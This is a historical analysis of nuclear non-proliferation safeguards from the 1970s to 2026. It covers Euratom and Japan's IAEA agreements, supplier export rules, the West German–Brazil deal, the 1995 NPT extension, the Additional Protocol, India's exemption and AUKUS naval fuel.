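West Germany and its partners did not ratify as soon as the model agreement was ready. They wanted a separate agreement for Euratom, because its members had already given it some of their sovereign powers over nuclear material. Euratom, its non-nuclear members and the IAEA signed a compromise in April 1973. Euratom inspectors would continue their own work, and IAEA inspectors would visit at the same time and could do part of their job by observing them, but the IAEA kept the right to reach its own conclusions.

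West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg all ratified the NPT on 2 May 1975. Their safeguards agreement with the IAEA did not enter into force until February 1977, after long arguments about how IAEA and Euratom inspectors would share the work. The European Commission (1979) recalled "lengthy and difficult discussions" and chose an entirely different text, meant to have the same practical results, for the agreement on Britain's voluntary offer.

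Japan waited to see what Euratom would get and then asked for the same. It ratified the treaty on 8 June 1976, and its safeguards agreement entered into force in December 1977, more than nine years after the treaty opened for signature. Under a protocol to the agreement, Japan would receive treatment comparable to Euratom's if its national safeguards system was as effective and as independent of plant operators as Euratom's.

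### What the limits bought and what they cost

The wait brought most of the industrial states that American officials had worried about in the 1960s into the treaty. All declared civil nuclear material in West Germany, Italy and Japan was now under IAEA safeguards. No one can know whether these states would have ratified on stricter terms, but at least West Germany would probably have refused for some time, given its conditions of 1969 and the division in its parliament.

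Some of the limits did little to weaken inspections. A state that turns down one inspector gets another, and an inspector who keeps a company's secrets can still count its plutonium. The IAEA can also reasonably save effort by relying on national accounts of nuclear material, as long as it makes its own measurements.

The limits on access and information did more harm. Inspectors saw only agreed points at declared plants and got their information mostly from the state itself, so they had little chance of finding a plant that the state had hidden. The negotiators knew this, and Farley had said so in 1967. Italy's governor at the IAEA told the committee that he could not conceive of the IAEA dealing with material that a state had not declared. Ozga reports that American representatives told an IAEA official that the agency need not look for secret activities, because the United States would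 supply information when necessary. Iraq later built a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites.

Ozga concludes that the industrial states put commercial interests ahead of security. She judges them by a demanding standard, taken from the 1940s plans for international control of the whole nuclear industry, which governments had already rejected. She also quotes the lawyer Mason Willrich, who observed in 1968 that verifying the full ban on weapons would require access to any suspicious place, and that many states would probably find this unacceptable. But the committee could have done more without requiring such access. Letting the IAEA consider outside information would not have disrupted any factory, and would have given the agency grounds to request the special inspections that the model agreement already allowed.

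The ceilings also misdirected inspections, because they depend on how much nuclear material a country has rather than on whether anyone suspects it. VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2020), another part of Simpson and Elbahtimy's briefing book, says that most of the inspection effort went to Canada, West Germany and Japan, even as these countries came to look unlikely to build weapons. West Germany and Japan, which had worked hardest to limit inspection, thus received a large share of it. The protections they had won for their big commercial industries became standard terms, available even to a country that had a research reactor and was concealing nuclear work.

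## How suppliers added conditions after 1974 and what non-aligned states objected to

West Germany, Italy and Japan bargained over inspection before they ratified the treaty, but most developing countries joined without doing so. After 1974 the exporting countries tightened their terms of sale, and buyers that had already ratified had little left to bargain with.

Suppliers began adding conditions after India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. India had never signed the NPT, but it had promised Canada that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. It called the explosion peaceful.

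The United States then invited the other main exporters to confidential talks in London. Since 1971, treaty members had used the Zangger Committee to work out which exports required safeguards under Article III. But France had not signed the treaty and took no part in the committee, and rules that did not cover French companies would mostly have shifted business to them.

### The London guidelines

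By January 1978 the London group, later known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had fifteen members, all industrial countries. Each government sent the IAEA a letter saying it would follow the same set of rules, rather than signing a treaty. The agency circulated the letters in *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), usually known as INFCIRC/254. The letters said that safeguards should no longer be a matter of "commercial competition", so a buyer would not be able to get easier terms by going to a rival seller.

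The rules apply to a "trigger list" of materials and equipment. Before buying anything on the list, a government must promise not to use it for any nuclear explosive, which closed the loophole India had used. It must also protect the goods against theft and accept IAEA safeguards on them. If it buys technology for enrichment, reprocessing or making heavy water, the safeguards must also cover any plant of the same type it builds within an agreed period, so it cannot avoid inspection by copying what it bought.

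Other rules went beyond inspection. Suppliers "should exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, even to a buyer that accepts safeguards. If they sell one, they should encourage the buyer to let the supplier or several countries help run it. The buyer of an enrichment plant must agree not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent.

This combination disadvantaged NPT members. They had already opened all their civil nuclear material to inspectors, yet suppliers would be as reluctant to sell them an enrichment plant as they would be with a country outside the treaty. Non-members had to accept inspection only of what they bought or copied. Czechoslovakia and Poland wrote that they would sell only to countries with all their nuclear activities under safeguards, and the Soviet government said it would keep pressing the other suppliers to do the same.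 The group as a whole did not adopt that condition until 1992. Italy stated in a reservation that the guidelines could not limit its rights and obligations under Article IV, so at least one supplier thought the guidelines and the treaty might conflict.

### The American law of March 1978

Two months later the United States went further on its own. The *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* allowed a non-nuclear-weapon state to receive American reactors or fuel only if it had IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. The condition applied to export applications filed from September 1979, though the President could waive it if Congress did not object.

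Members of the NPT already met that condition, but the Act also gave Washington a veto over what customers did with their purchases. Under any new cooperation agreement, a customer needed American approval to reprocess spent fuel, enrich uranium, or choose where to store plutonium. The reprocessing requirement applied to any fuel used in an American-supplied reactor, even if the uranium came from elsewhere. Washington could also demand its goods back if the customer exploded a nuclear device or ended its safeguards agreement.

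These terms were also meant for existing customers. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §2153c*, the President had to start "immediately to renegotiate" the cooperation agreements already in force so that they met the new standard. The same clause, reprinted in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2153c*, preserved every right the United States held under the old agreements. Customers that had signed contracts lasting decades and built power stations around them now faced demands for additional conditions.

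In return, the Act required the President to negotiate an international authority that would guarantee fuel supplies, and to propose an interim stockpile large enough to run about a hundred big reactors for a year. To benefit, a non-nuclear state would have to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, build no new enrichment or reprocessing plants, and put any existing ones under international management. A government that wanted such a plant as insurance against an American cut-off would thus have had to give it up and rely on guarantees from an American-sponsored authority, which was never created.

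### What West Germany sold to Brazil

West Germany had already made the largest sale that the new rules were meant to prevent. On 27 June 1975, eight weeks after ratifying the NPT, it agreed to supply Brazil, which was still outside the treaty, with up to eight nuclear power stations over 15 years, along with the plants and training for the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021), a study of the German and Brazilian archives, values the deal at about 12 billion Deutschmarks and calls it the largest single export in German history.

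Brazil had first looked to the United States, which had sold it a reactor, Angra 1. But the Americans repeatedly refused to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology. Their embassy acknowledged in *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State* that these refusals had encouraged the Brazilians to turn to an unproven German process. American supplies of enriched fuel had also become uncertain. The German government expected the contract to bring jobs, access to Brazilian uranium and enough orders to keep its reactor industry competitive. Gerhard Flämig, a Social Democratic member of parliament, argued that the NPT gave Germany a right to make such sales, and that joining would otherwise have been pointless.

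Washington was concerned about the enrichment and reprocessing plants that West Germany planned to sell Brazil, not the power stations. In March 1975 Fred Iklé, the head of the American disarmament agency, told the West German ambassador that reprocessing made no economic sense for a country like Brazil, which raised the question of why Brazil wanted to do it. *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy* records him pointing out that the United States had more than fifty reactors and no reprocessing plant in operation. Days later the Americans asked Bonn to reconsider. If the sale went ahead, they wanted the Germans to co-own the sensitive plants and keep technical staff in them. *Telegram 69772 From the Department of State to the Embassy* also shows that Bonn had asked Brazil to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities and to renounce nuclear explosives, and that Brazil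 had refused both requests. Safeguards would therefore cover the German goods but not the rest of Brazil's nuclear programme.

Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, did not push much harder, because he expected France to take the contract if Germany dropped it. President Carter, who took office in January 1977, pressed Bonn harder to cancel the sale, or at least to suspend it until the London group could agree on a moratorium on enrichment and reprocessing exports. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt replied that Germany honoured its contracts. In Brazil the pressure united government and opposition. Cameron (2018), in *Technology, politics, and development*, found that even the deal's domestic critics did not want to cancel it. Most complained that it left Brazil too dependent on foreigners.

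Brazil had asked West Germany for gas centrifuges, but these belonged to Urenco, a company that West Germany shared with Britain and the Netherlands, and the British and Dutch refused. Peter Hermes, who led the German negotiators, also thought centrifuges too dangerous to sell because they could produce uranium for weapons. Germany instead offered the jet nozzle, an experimental process that shoots uranium gas around a tight curve so that the heavier molecules drift to the outside. The process used enormous amounts of electricity, which Hermes thought would make it hard to misuse, although South Africa later made weapons material with a similar method. Nuclebras, Brazil's state nuclear company, would pay to develop the jet nozzle, according to Gall (1976).

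Urenco was to supply Brazil with enriched uranium until the nozzle plant was ready, but the Dutch then held up the supply because they wanted Brazil to join the NPT first. In 1978 the parties agreed that any separated plutonium would be stored in Brazil under German supervision and IAEA safeguards, and that the British and the Dutch would have access on request.

Brazil got only one working power station from the eight planned in the deal. Six were never built, and the German broadcaster DW reports that Angra 2 joined the grid in 2000, after 24 years of construction, while Angra 3 is still unfinished. The jet-nozzle enrichment process failed technically and economically, according to the Wilson Center, an American research institute that blames the choice of that process on American opposition to selling centrifuges. Foreign pressure therefore explains why Brazil got the wrong enrichment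 technology, but probably not why it got so few reactors, since Bandarra attributes the slowdown in the 1980s to changed priorities in both countries.

Pressure on the supplier did not keep Brazil from enriching uranium either. After the suppliers kept Brazil from buying centrifuges that would have been inspected, its navy secretly developed its own outside IAEA safeguards, and the government announced in 1987 that they worked. But an inspected plant might have taught Brazilian engineers the same skills sooner, so it is hard to know whether the refusal made a bomb more or less likely.

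### Five complaints

Non-aligned governments had objected to these developments since the late 1970s. They stated their objections most fully in April and May 1995, when the treaty's members met in New York to review it and decide how long it should last. The best account of the meeting is *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) by ACRONYM, a British disarmament institute that favoured faster disarmament.

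Iran led the criticism of how exporters made their rules. Its delegates called the suppliers' meetings secretive and wanted a body of all treaty members to replace them. Indonesia wanted binding rules that every country had helped to write. The NPT, however, does not give buyers a vote on export rules. Article III requires exporters to insist on safeguards but does not set up a committee to decide which goods need them, and no article prevents sellers from agreeing on stricter terms among themselves. The members of the Zangger Committee replied that any actual or potential supplier could join if it accepted the committee's rules, but this did not help countries that only bought. Britain said that controls were a problem only for countries "like Iran", whose intentions many doubted, and Iran retorted that certain powers were claiming a right to judge other people's intentions. The suppliers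 were within their legal rights, but Britain had conceded that a few governments were doing the judging.

The complaint about denied technology has more support in the treaty's text. Under Article IV, members undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and materials. The American delegation replied that the article was not "an assistance or resource transfer provision", and Canada said that each country could choose its own partners. Australia and Britain argued that most developing countries had little nuclear industry for other reasons, such as cost, a shortage of engineers, and cheaper sources of energy. Some evidence supported them. ACRONYM reports that Indonesia said it was satisfied with nuclear cooperation so far, and that Malaysia, which wanted a forum for complaints, had not experienced discrimination itself. Goodman also finds little evidence that export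 controls have obstructed peaceful programmes. Researchers have since tested this question statistically.

Still, a company turning down a customer is different from all the main exporters agreeing on restraint towards customers who have kept their promises. In a committee on 4 May, Iran's delegate tried to limit such restraint by proposing that, once safeguards had been strengthened, no nuclear-weapon state could deny a member peaceful technology unless the IAEA had established that the member was breaking the rules. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 9th Meeting* (1995), Indonesia supported the proposal, while the United States, Italy, Sweden, South Korea and others rejected it. The opponents wanted to keep the right to refuse a sale on suspicion. They had a good reason, since a secret programme can go unproved for a long time, but it meant that a country could pass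 every inspection and still not qualify for what it wanted to buy.

The non-aligned states' third objection was that countries outside the treaty had often got better terms than members. West Germany had offered Brazil a complete fuel cycle while Brazil kept part of its programme closed to inspectors. Iran accused nuclear-weapon states of having supplied Israel generously. Article III appears to allow sales to outsiders with safeguards only on the goods sold, although Austria's delegate argued in 1995 that it implied safeguards on all the buyer's nuclear activities. The United States replied that it gave preference to treaty members. The non-aligned states were right about this for most of the treaty's first two decades, as the Soviet letter of 1978 had more or less admitted. Suppliers eventually set stricter terms for outsiders but did not make access easier for members, and in 2008 they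 exempted India from the stricter terms.

Many governments also objected that inspection had gone ahead while disarmament had not. Tanzania called Article III contentious because it obliged only non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. Venezuela observed that the "early date" in Article VI could not mean 25 years later, and the non-aligned group said there were more nuclear weapons than in 1970. The American delegate replied that his country was dismantling up to 2,000 warheads a year and had cut its active strategic stockpile by nearly 60 per cent. Most of those reductions had come at the end of the Cold War, after two decades in which the arsenals had grown. The complaint is strong under Article VI, but the treaty does not make inspection depend on disarmament.

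The last complaint was about how the IAEA is funded. Members must pay for inspections through their annual dues, but technical assistance depends mainly on voluntary contributions, which donors can reduce or pay late. Developing countries saw this as a sign that inspections mattered more than assistance. The NPT does not regulate the agency's budget, and Article IV does not say how much help countries must give or through whom. Donors could reply that assistance had grown steadily since 1968, and that the 1971 formula had protected poor members from most of the rising cost of inspections. Some donors also gave extra money for projects in NPT countries, but the IAEA's own assistance fund, as its staff told the 1995 conference, did not distinguish between developing countries that had joined the treaty and those that had not.

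### Ten years of talks about supply

Governments tried three times to settle the argument over technology. In October 1977 Carter launched the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, in which experts from several dozen countries compared reactors, fuels and ways of handling waste. Many other governments suspected it was meant to talk them out of enrichment and reprocessing. The experts finished in February 1980 without finding a fuel cycle that could not be misused. They did not recommend giving up reprocessing, and accepted that the right choice would vary by country. The organisers had agreed at the start that the results would not be binding, and several countries would probably have stayed away otherwise.

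In 1980 the IAEA's Board set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply, open to all members of the agency, to find ways of making nuclear trade more predictable while staying consistent with non-proliferation. The committee made some progress on practical matters, such as emergency supplies and procedures for revising contracts, but it could not agree on principles and stopped work in 1987. That spring a United Nations conference on peaceful nuclear cooperation met in Geneva for three weeks. Developing countries had first called for the conference ten years earlier, and it also ended without agreed principles.

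Buyers wanted suppliers to promise not to add conditions once a buyer had accepted safeguards and signed a contract, but suppliers wanted to remain free to do so if another country conducted a nuclear test as India had. Congress had written that freedom into American law, so American diplomats could not easily bargain it away. The committee also included countries such as India, which had not joined the NPT and would not accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities in exchange for a guarantee. The buyers therefore included both NPT members and non-members, although one of the members' grievances was the favourable treatment of non-members.

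The talks also became less urgent. In the mid-1970s governments had expected a shortage of uranium and a rush to build reactors. By the time the Geneva conference opened, a year after the Chernobyl accident, few reactors were being ordered and fuel was plentiful. Few buyers needed an assurance of supply badly enough to make concessions for it, and suppliers had little reason to offer one.

### Tighter terms in 1992

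After the Gulf War of 1991, the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme led the Nuclear Suppliers Group to meet for the first time in more than a decade. In Warsaw in 1992, the group extended its controls to dual-use goods, ordinary industrial equipment that could also help make a bomb. It also required comprehensive safeguards for new nuclear sales to non-nuclear-weapon states, so a country could no longer buy a reactor while keeping a separate programme uninspected.

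This met the complaint about outsiders, but not all non-aligned states welcomed it. In the committee debate of 4 May 1995, Iran proposed deleting a paragraph on comprehensive safeguards as a condition of supply, arguing that other parts of the document covered the subject. China also questioned the wording, and Russia asked to limit the paragraph to new supply arrangements so that existing contracts would not be affected. The United States had not exempted existing contracts from the conditions it added in 1978.

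### The bargain of May 1995

The treaty's original 25-year term was ending, and a majority of its members would decide how long to extend it. For the first time since 1968, the nuclear-weapon states needed votes that the non-nuclear states could withhold.

The deadline had produced some results before the conference opened on 17 April. In January the United States gave up its demand for a right to leave a future test-ban treaty after ten years. On 6 April Britain and France dropped their demand for exceptions to the ban, and the five nuclear powers issued new assurances that they would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, though all but China attached conditions. Venezuela's delegate said these assurances would have had a greater impact if they had not come on the eve of the conference.

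The non-aligned states failed to use the deadline as a bloc. Indonesia and others wanted to extend the treaty by 25 years at a time. Non-aligned ministers met at Bandung from 25 to 27 April to agree on this, but many members had already promised to support indefinite extension, and a group of African countries led by Benin refused to break that promise. The United States had lobbied hard, sending South Africa almost weekly diplomatic messages. Of the 116 governments that spoke in the opening debate, 78 favoured indefinite extension. Canada then collected 104 signatures for it, more than the 90 needed.

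Pressure was only part of the reason. South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons before joining the treaty, and many had expected it to support a limited extension. On 19 April its foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, asked what would happen if the treaty's survival depended on conditions that nobody met. The treaty would end, and non-nuclear states would lose its limits on their neighbours. He proposed making the treaty permanent while adding a set of principles as a "yardstick" for progress and strengthening its review process. Some non-aligned diplomats called the proposal a betrayal. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, made it the basis of private talks among 25 countries.

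On 11 May the conference adopted the resulting package without a vote. The extension was one of three linked decisions, and the non-aligned states obtained the following in exchange for accepting it:

| Concession | What it provided | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and Objectives | A test-ban treaty by 1996; talks on ending production of fissile material for weapons; more openness about export controls; preference for treaty members in peaceful cooperation | Any other deadline, or a penalty for failure |
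| Stronger review process | Ten-day preparatory meetings in each of the three years before a review conference, to discuss substance as well as procedure | Power to bind anyone |
| Middle East resolution | A call for every state in the region to join the NPT, and for a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Any mention of Israel by name, or a date |

The Middle East resolution was a separate decision, adopted just after the package. The Arab states had wanted it to name Israel, the only country in the region with significant unsafeguarded nuclear facilities, and several had said they could not accept a permanent treaty while Israel stayed outside it. The United States refused to let the resolution name Israel, and the Arab states accepted milder wording. In return, the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored the resolution themselves, which made it harder for them to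 disown later.

Several of the principles addressed old complaints, including those that called for dependable funding of the IAEA's technical assistance and confirmed comprehensive safeguards as a condition of new supply. Iran's ambassador described the outcome as a "conditional indefinite extension". But the extension decision contained no condition, so the treaty would remain in force even if no one carried out the principles. The Philippines, which had co-sponsored Canada's proposal, called the new mechanisms "sugar coated" and said states had given up a bit too much for them. Syria said that only the good faith of the nuclear-weapon states could now remedy the treaty's faults.

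By making the treaty permanent, the non-nuclear states gave up any further vote on its extension. The value of that vote is debatable. Under the plan proposed by Indonesia and ten other countries, each new 25-year period would have begun automatically unless a majority voted against it, and most countries seem unlikely to have voted to release their neighbours from a ban on nuclear weapons. But the months before the conference had shown that even an improbable threat could win concessions from the nuclear powers. France had never accepted a date for the test ban until the non-nuclear states insisted on 1996. A second vote in 2020 would have given the non-nuclear states another chance to apply such pressure.

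China and France had also blocked a commitment to stop testing in the meantime, and agreed only to "utmost restraint". China exploded a nuclear device on 15 May, four days after the extension, and France resumed testing in September. Negotiators completed the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has not entered into force.

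## Who refused the Additional Protocol and who obtained exceptions, 1997–2026

The 1995 conference made the treaty permanent but did not widen the inspectors' access. In 1997, to address the gaps that Iraq had exposed, the IAEA's Board approved the model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its comprehensive safeguards agreement. A state that does so must tell the IAEA about its uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and research that involves no nuclear material. It must also let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice to resolve questions, though it may hide commercial or security secrets from them through arrangements called managed access. Joining is voluntary, and governments have argued since 1997 about whether it should be.

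### Who has accepted it

In June 2026 the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna counted 140 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. India and the five nuclear-weapon states have their own versions of the protocol, which makes 146 in all. The total now grows slowly. It was 143 at the end of 2024, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Guinea and Somalia have been added since.

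By the same count, 47 states had a safeguards agreement but no Protocol, and most of them have little to inspect. *The Unspectacular Future of the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hibbs, 2012) named Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Syria and Venezuela as exceptions with significant nuclear activities. None of the six had brought the Protocol into force by June 2026, though Iran has twice applied it for a few years and then stopped. Saudi Arabia now belongs on the list because it plans to build power reactors. So do Belarus, which runs two, and Algeria, which has research reactors. Algeria signed the Protocol in 2018 but had not brought it into force as of the IAEA's December 2024 country-by-country list, *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*.

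### Why Japan, Canada and the EU states agreed

Japan brought its Protocol into force in 1999 and Canada in 2000. The EU's non-nuclear members followed together in April 2004. John Carlson, who ran Australia's safeguards office, told Hibbs that states accept the Protocol because they "want assurance that their neighbors' nuclear programs are transparent" and want to give their neighbours the same assurance. Japan and the EU states had opened all their declared material to inspectors decades earlier, so the Protocol added less burden for them than it would have for a country that had kept part of its programme closed.

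States that accepted the Protocol could also expect fewer routine inspections. Under the 1971 rules, inspectors normally checked the spent fuel at a power reactor every three months, because a state with a hidden reprocessing plant might need only about that long to turn the fuel's plutonium into a weapon. Once the IAEA has used the Protocol to reach its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use, it can treat a hidden plant as unlikely, and inspectors need to check the fuel only about once a year, with some random visits at short notice. Japan, whose companies had complained about inspection since 1967, qualified for this treatment in 2004, and Canada received its first broader conclusion in 2005.

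A state does not qualify just by signing the Protocol. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reported in June 2026 that the IAEA had reached the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with the Protocol in force.

Some governments first had to disclose past activities that they had not reported. Canada and Sweden did so and helped the IAEA account for them. South Korea waited longer. Hibbs recounts that the IAEA received information from 1994 about South Korean experiments in enriching uranium with lasers, and in 1997 found plutonium particles at another site. South Korea denied everything for nearly a decade and refused an informal request to see the laser equipment. It began applying the Protocol in February 2004, and six months later the IAEA reported to its Board that South Korea had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without declaring either. The Board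 expressed concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council, so the main consequence for South Korea was embarrassment.

### Brazil and its inspectors from Argentina

Brazil enriches uranium, runs two power reactors and is developing a reactor for a submarine. It has refused the Protocol under both left-wing and right-wing presidents, arguing that its existing safeguards are as good.

In 1991 Brazil and Argentina, which had both enriched uranium in secret, set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Under a further agreement with both governments and ABACC, the IAEA also inspects all nuclear material in both countries. The two rivals opened their plants to each other before they joined the NPT, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

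Despite the arrangement, Brazil and the IAEA quarrelled in 2004, when Brazil was preparing to open a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. Brazil had put panels in front of the centrifuges, which its navy had designed, and would not let inspectors look behind them, saying the design was a trade secret. Some foreign experts suspected that Brazil was hiding technology copied from Urenco, the European company that had been kept from selling Brazil centrifuges in the 1970s.

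Inspectors can account for the uranium in such a plant without seeing the centrifuges. They measure what goes in and what comes out, but they also need to be sure that no hidden pipe draws off material or feeds it back for further enrichment. Under a settlement reached in late 2004, Brazil reduced the panels so that inspectors could see the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges, but not the centrifuges themselves.

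The settlement was consistent with the 1971 model agreement, which lets a state protect sensitive steps in a process if inspectors can measure around them. But limiting inspectors' view of the machines makes it harder to judge how much the machines can enrich, and therefore how quickly the country could make weapons material if it expelled the inspectors. Urenco and Japan had let inspectors into their centrifuge halls, but any country that wanted to show less could now cite Brazil.

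Brazil probably refused the Protocol partly because of its navy. The navy makes the country's centrifuges, and the Protocol covers centrifuge workshops. The navy is also building a prototype submarine reactor on land at Iperó, in the state of São Paulo. The model agreement would normally exempt submarine fuel from inspection, but Brazil's agreement with ABACC and the IAEA instead provides for "special procedures", which Brazil began discussing with the IAEA in 2022. In public, Brazil instead ties its refusal to disarmament by the nuclear powers. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out new restrictions until they had made progress on disarmament. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(4) Cooperation with the IAEA* (2024) records that in 2023 Brazil's delegate called proposals that deepened the imbalance between disarmament and non-proliferation "the wrong medicine for the ailments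 of the regime".

Brazil also obtained an exception from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, of which it is a member. The group had considered requiring the Protocol for all nuclear trade, but in June 2011 it settled for requiring it only from buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Brazil had objected even to that, so the final rule lets a buyer that does not yet have a Protocol qualify through other "appropriate safeguards agreements" with the IAEA, and gives a regional inspection system as an example. ABACC is the only such system outside Europe, where the Euratom states already had the Protocol.

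Defenders of this exception say that inspectors from a former rival have a strong reason to be thorough, and that both countries belong to a treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America. But ABACC does not provide for short-notice inspections. It is good at confirming that declared material is where it should be, but it gives much less assurance about undeclared sites. The Protocol was written to provide that assurance. Argentine officials told foreign colleagues in private that Brazil's resistance to the Protocol troubled them. Hibbs reports that Argentina may not want to act alone, so it might have signed by now if Brazil had.

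### Egypt and Israel

Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981, while Israel stayed outside the treaty and has never acknowledged its nuclear weapons. Some diplomats told Hibbs that Egypt opposed any additional verification commitment on principle, and Egyptian officials have sometimes said that they will not accept the Protocol until Israel disarms. The 1995 Middle East resolution was supposed to address this grievance. In 2010 the treaty's members agreed to hold a conference in 2012 on a regional zone free of weapons of mass destruction, but it never took place, and in 2013 Egypt walked out of an NPT meeting in protest.

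Egypt has no formal exception and needs none, because the treaty does not require the Protocol. Refusing has done Egypt little harm, and Russia has been building four large power reactors there, at El Dabaa on the Mediterranean coast, since 2022. But inspectors have weaker tools in a country that, by Hibbs's account, once failed to declare all its nuclear activities. An Egyptian diplomat could reply that further inspections are one of the few things Egypt can still withhold, after the Arab states gave up their vote on the treaty's extension in 1995 in return for a resolution that nobody carried out. That complaint is fair, but refusing the Protocol has not brought Israel any closer to joining the treaty.

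### Whether it should stay voluntary

Most of the Non-Aligned Movement shares Egypt and Brazil's position. The movement holds that a comprehensive safeguards agreement fulfils Article III of the NPT, and that any further measures are voluntary and must remain so. In 2000 the Netherlands and Sweden proposed making the Protocol a requirement for NPT members, but others said it was too early. In 2010 the members agreed only to "encourage" it. At the 2023 preparatory meeting for the next review conference, Iran argued that calls for new commitments were unacceptable while the nuclear-weapon states were failing to disarm. Russia said it wanted every state to adopt the Protocol but that nobody should impose it.

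Canada, Australia and nine European and Pacific partners took the opposite position the next year. In the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a paper for the treaty's members, they asked the coming conference to affirm that a safeguards agreement and a Protocol together are the current standard under Article III. They also wanted every state to require a Protocol before making new nuclear supply arrangements.

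The non-aligned states have the better legal case. Article III calls for an agreement with the IAEA, and the states that wrote the model agreement in 1971 deliberately left out most of what the Protocol contains. The IAEA's General Conference, in which all members vote, has accepted that concluding a Protocol is a "sovereign decision" and that a state is bound only after it has done so. The Conference calls the two agreements together the "enhanced verification standard" for states that have both, and avoids saying anything about states that don't.

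The movement's members have been less united in practice. Hibbs found that 75 of them had concluded a Protocol by 2012, and that Chile, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had openly broken with the bloc's position in 2010. Indonesia now calls the Protocol critical to non-proliferation. South Africa has had one since 2002 and, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace, would like every state to join but wants it to remain voluntary. Such governments have accepted the inspections themselves but object to making them compulsory.

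### The quarrel over the state-level approach

Some of these governments suspected that the IAEA would soon get by other means what they had refused to give it. The agency had begun to plan inspections country by country, instead of applying the same checklist to every plant of a given type. Under this "state-level" approach, analysts gather information about a country from its declarations, trade records, satellite images and sometimes other governments' intelligence. They work out the most plausible ways it could make a weapon and focus inspections on those. The IAEA had first done this in countries with the broader conclusion, where it was reducing inspections anyway. By 2012 it was planning to extend the method to every country with a safeguards agreement.

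Russia led the objections, which Argentina, Brazil, Iran and others shared. They complained that the Board had never approved the idea. They also feared that analysts would judge countries by their politics and that Western intelligence would steer the inspectors. In 1971, Australia's delegate had voiced a similar fear of false reports.

In September 2012 the General Conference asked for an explanation. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, gave one in 2013 and a much longer one in 2014. He assured members that the approach created no new rights or obligations, that the agency would weigh only a fixed set of technical factors, such as a country's fuel cycle and the quality of its accounting, and that inspectors would keep checking declared material everywhere. The conference welcomed these assurances in September 2014, and the dispute died down. By June 2023 the IAEA had approved such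 plans for 135 states, including 26 without a Protocol.

The critics obtained written limits, and the IAEA kept its method. The method's supporters had a strong argument, because the old formula had concentrated inspections in countries that few people suspected. But any method that treats countries differently depends on the judgement of the people using it. The IAEA would have had less trouble if it had asked the Board first.

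### India's exemption of 2008

India received much more than Brazil did, without joining the treaty. It had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998 and would not accept the comprehensive safeguards that the Nuclear Suppliers Group had required for new sales since 1992. In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to reopen nuclear trade between their countries. The US Congress passed a law allowing it in 2006. In September 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their rule, after Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few others had held out for conditions.

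In exchange, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 existing or planned reactors under permanent inspection, to continue its voluntary pause in nuclear testing, and not to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. It also concluded an Additional Protocol, which mostly concerns exports and gives inspectors no right to visit undeclared places. Critics regard the protocol as weak, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns for stricter controls.

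India's other eight reactors stayed closed to inspectors. India is short of uranium, and once it could import fuel for its power stations, it could keep more of its own uranium for weapons. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it, but China sold it more reactors anyway, saying that an earlier contract covered them. India had built nuclear weapons and still qualified for the civil trade that other states had given up such weapons to get. This was the most extreme case of what non-aligned states had complained about in 1995.

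Bush's officials replied that India was never going to disarm to join the NPT, that it had not spread its technology to others, and that the deal would put more of its reactors under inspection. All three points were reasonable, and the last has proved true. The officials also predicted American reactor sales, but the Arms Control Association notes that no American company has sold India a reactor since the deal.

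### Submarine fuel for Australia

In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership under which Australia will acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The first are planned for the early 2030s and will be second-hand American boats. Their reactors run on weapon-grade uranium, and by outside estimates each holds several hundred kilograms, enough for at least a dozen bombs.

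Australia would be the first non-nuclear-weapon state to use the model agreement's exemption for naval fuel, and is negotiating the terms with the IAEA. China has called the transfer of the fuel to Australia a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's purpose. Indonesia, which lies between Australia and the South China Sea, asked the treaty's 2022 review conference to give naval fuel closer scrutiny.

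The three AUKUS partners argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid naval reactors. The reactors will arrive as sealed units that never need refuelling, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. In 1997 it became the first country to bring the Additional Protocol into force, so inspectors can look for a hidden plant that could turn the fuel into weapons. Few people seriously suspect Australia of wanting to do that. The wider risk is that another country, perhaps with a worse record and no Additional Protocol, will ask for the same exemption, and the IAEA will find it hard to refuse a procedure it has already accepted.

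### Three American bargains over enrichment

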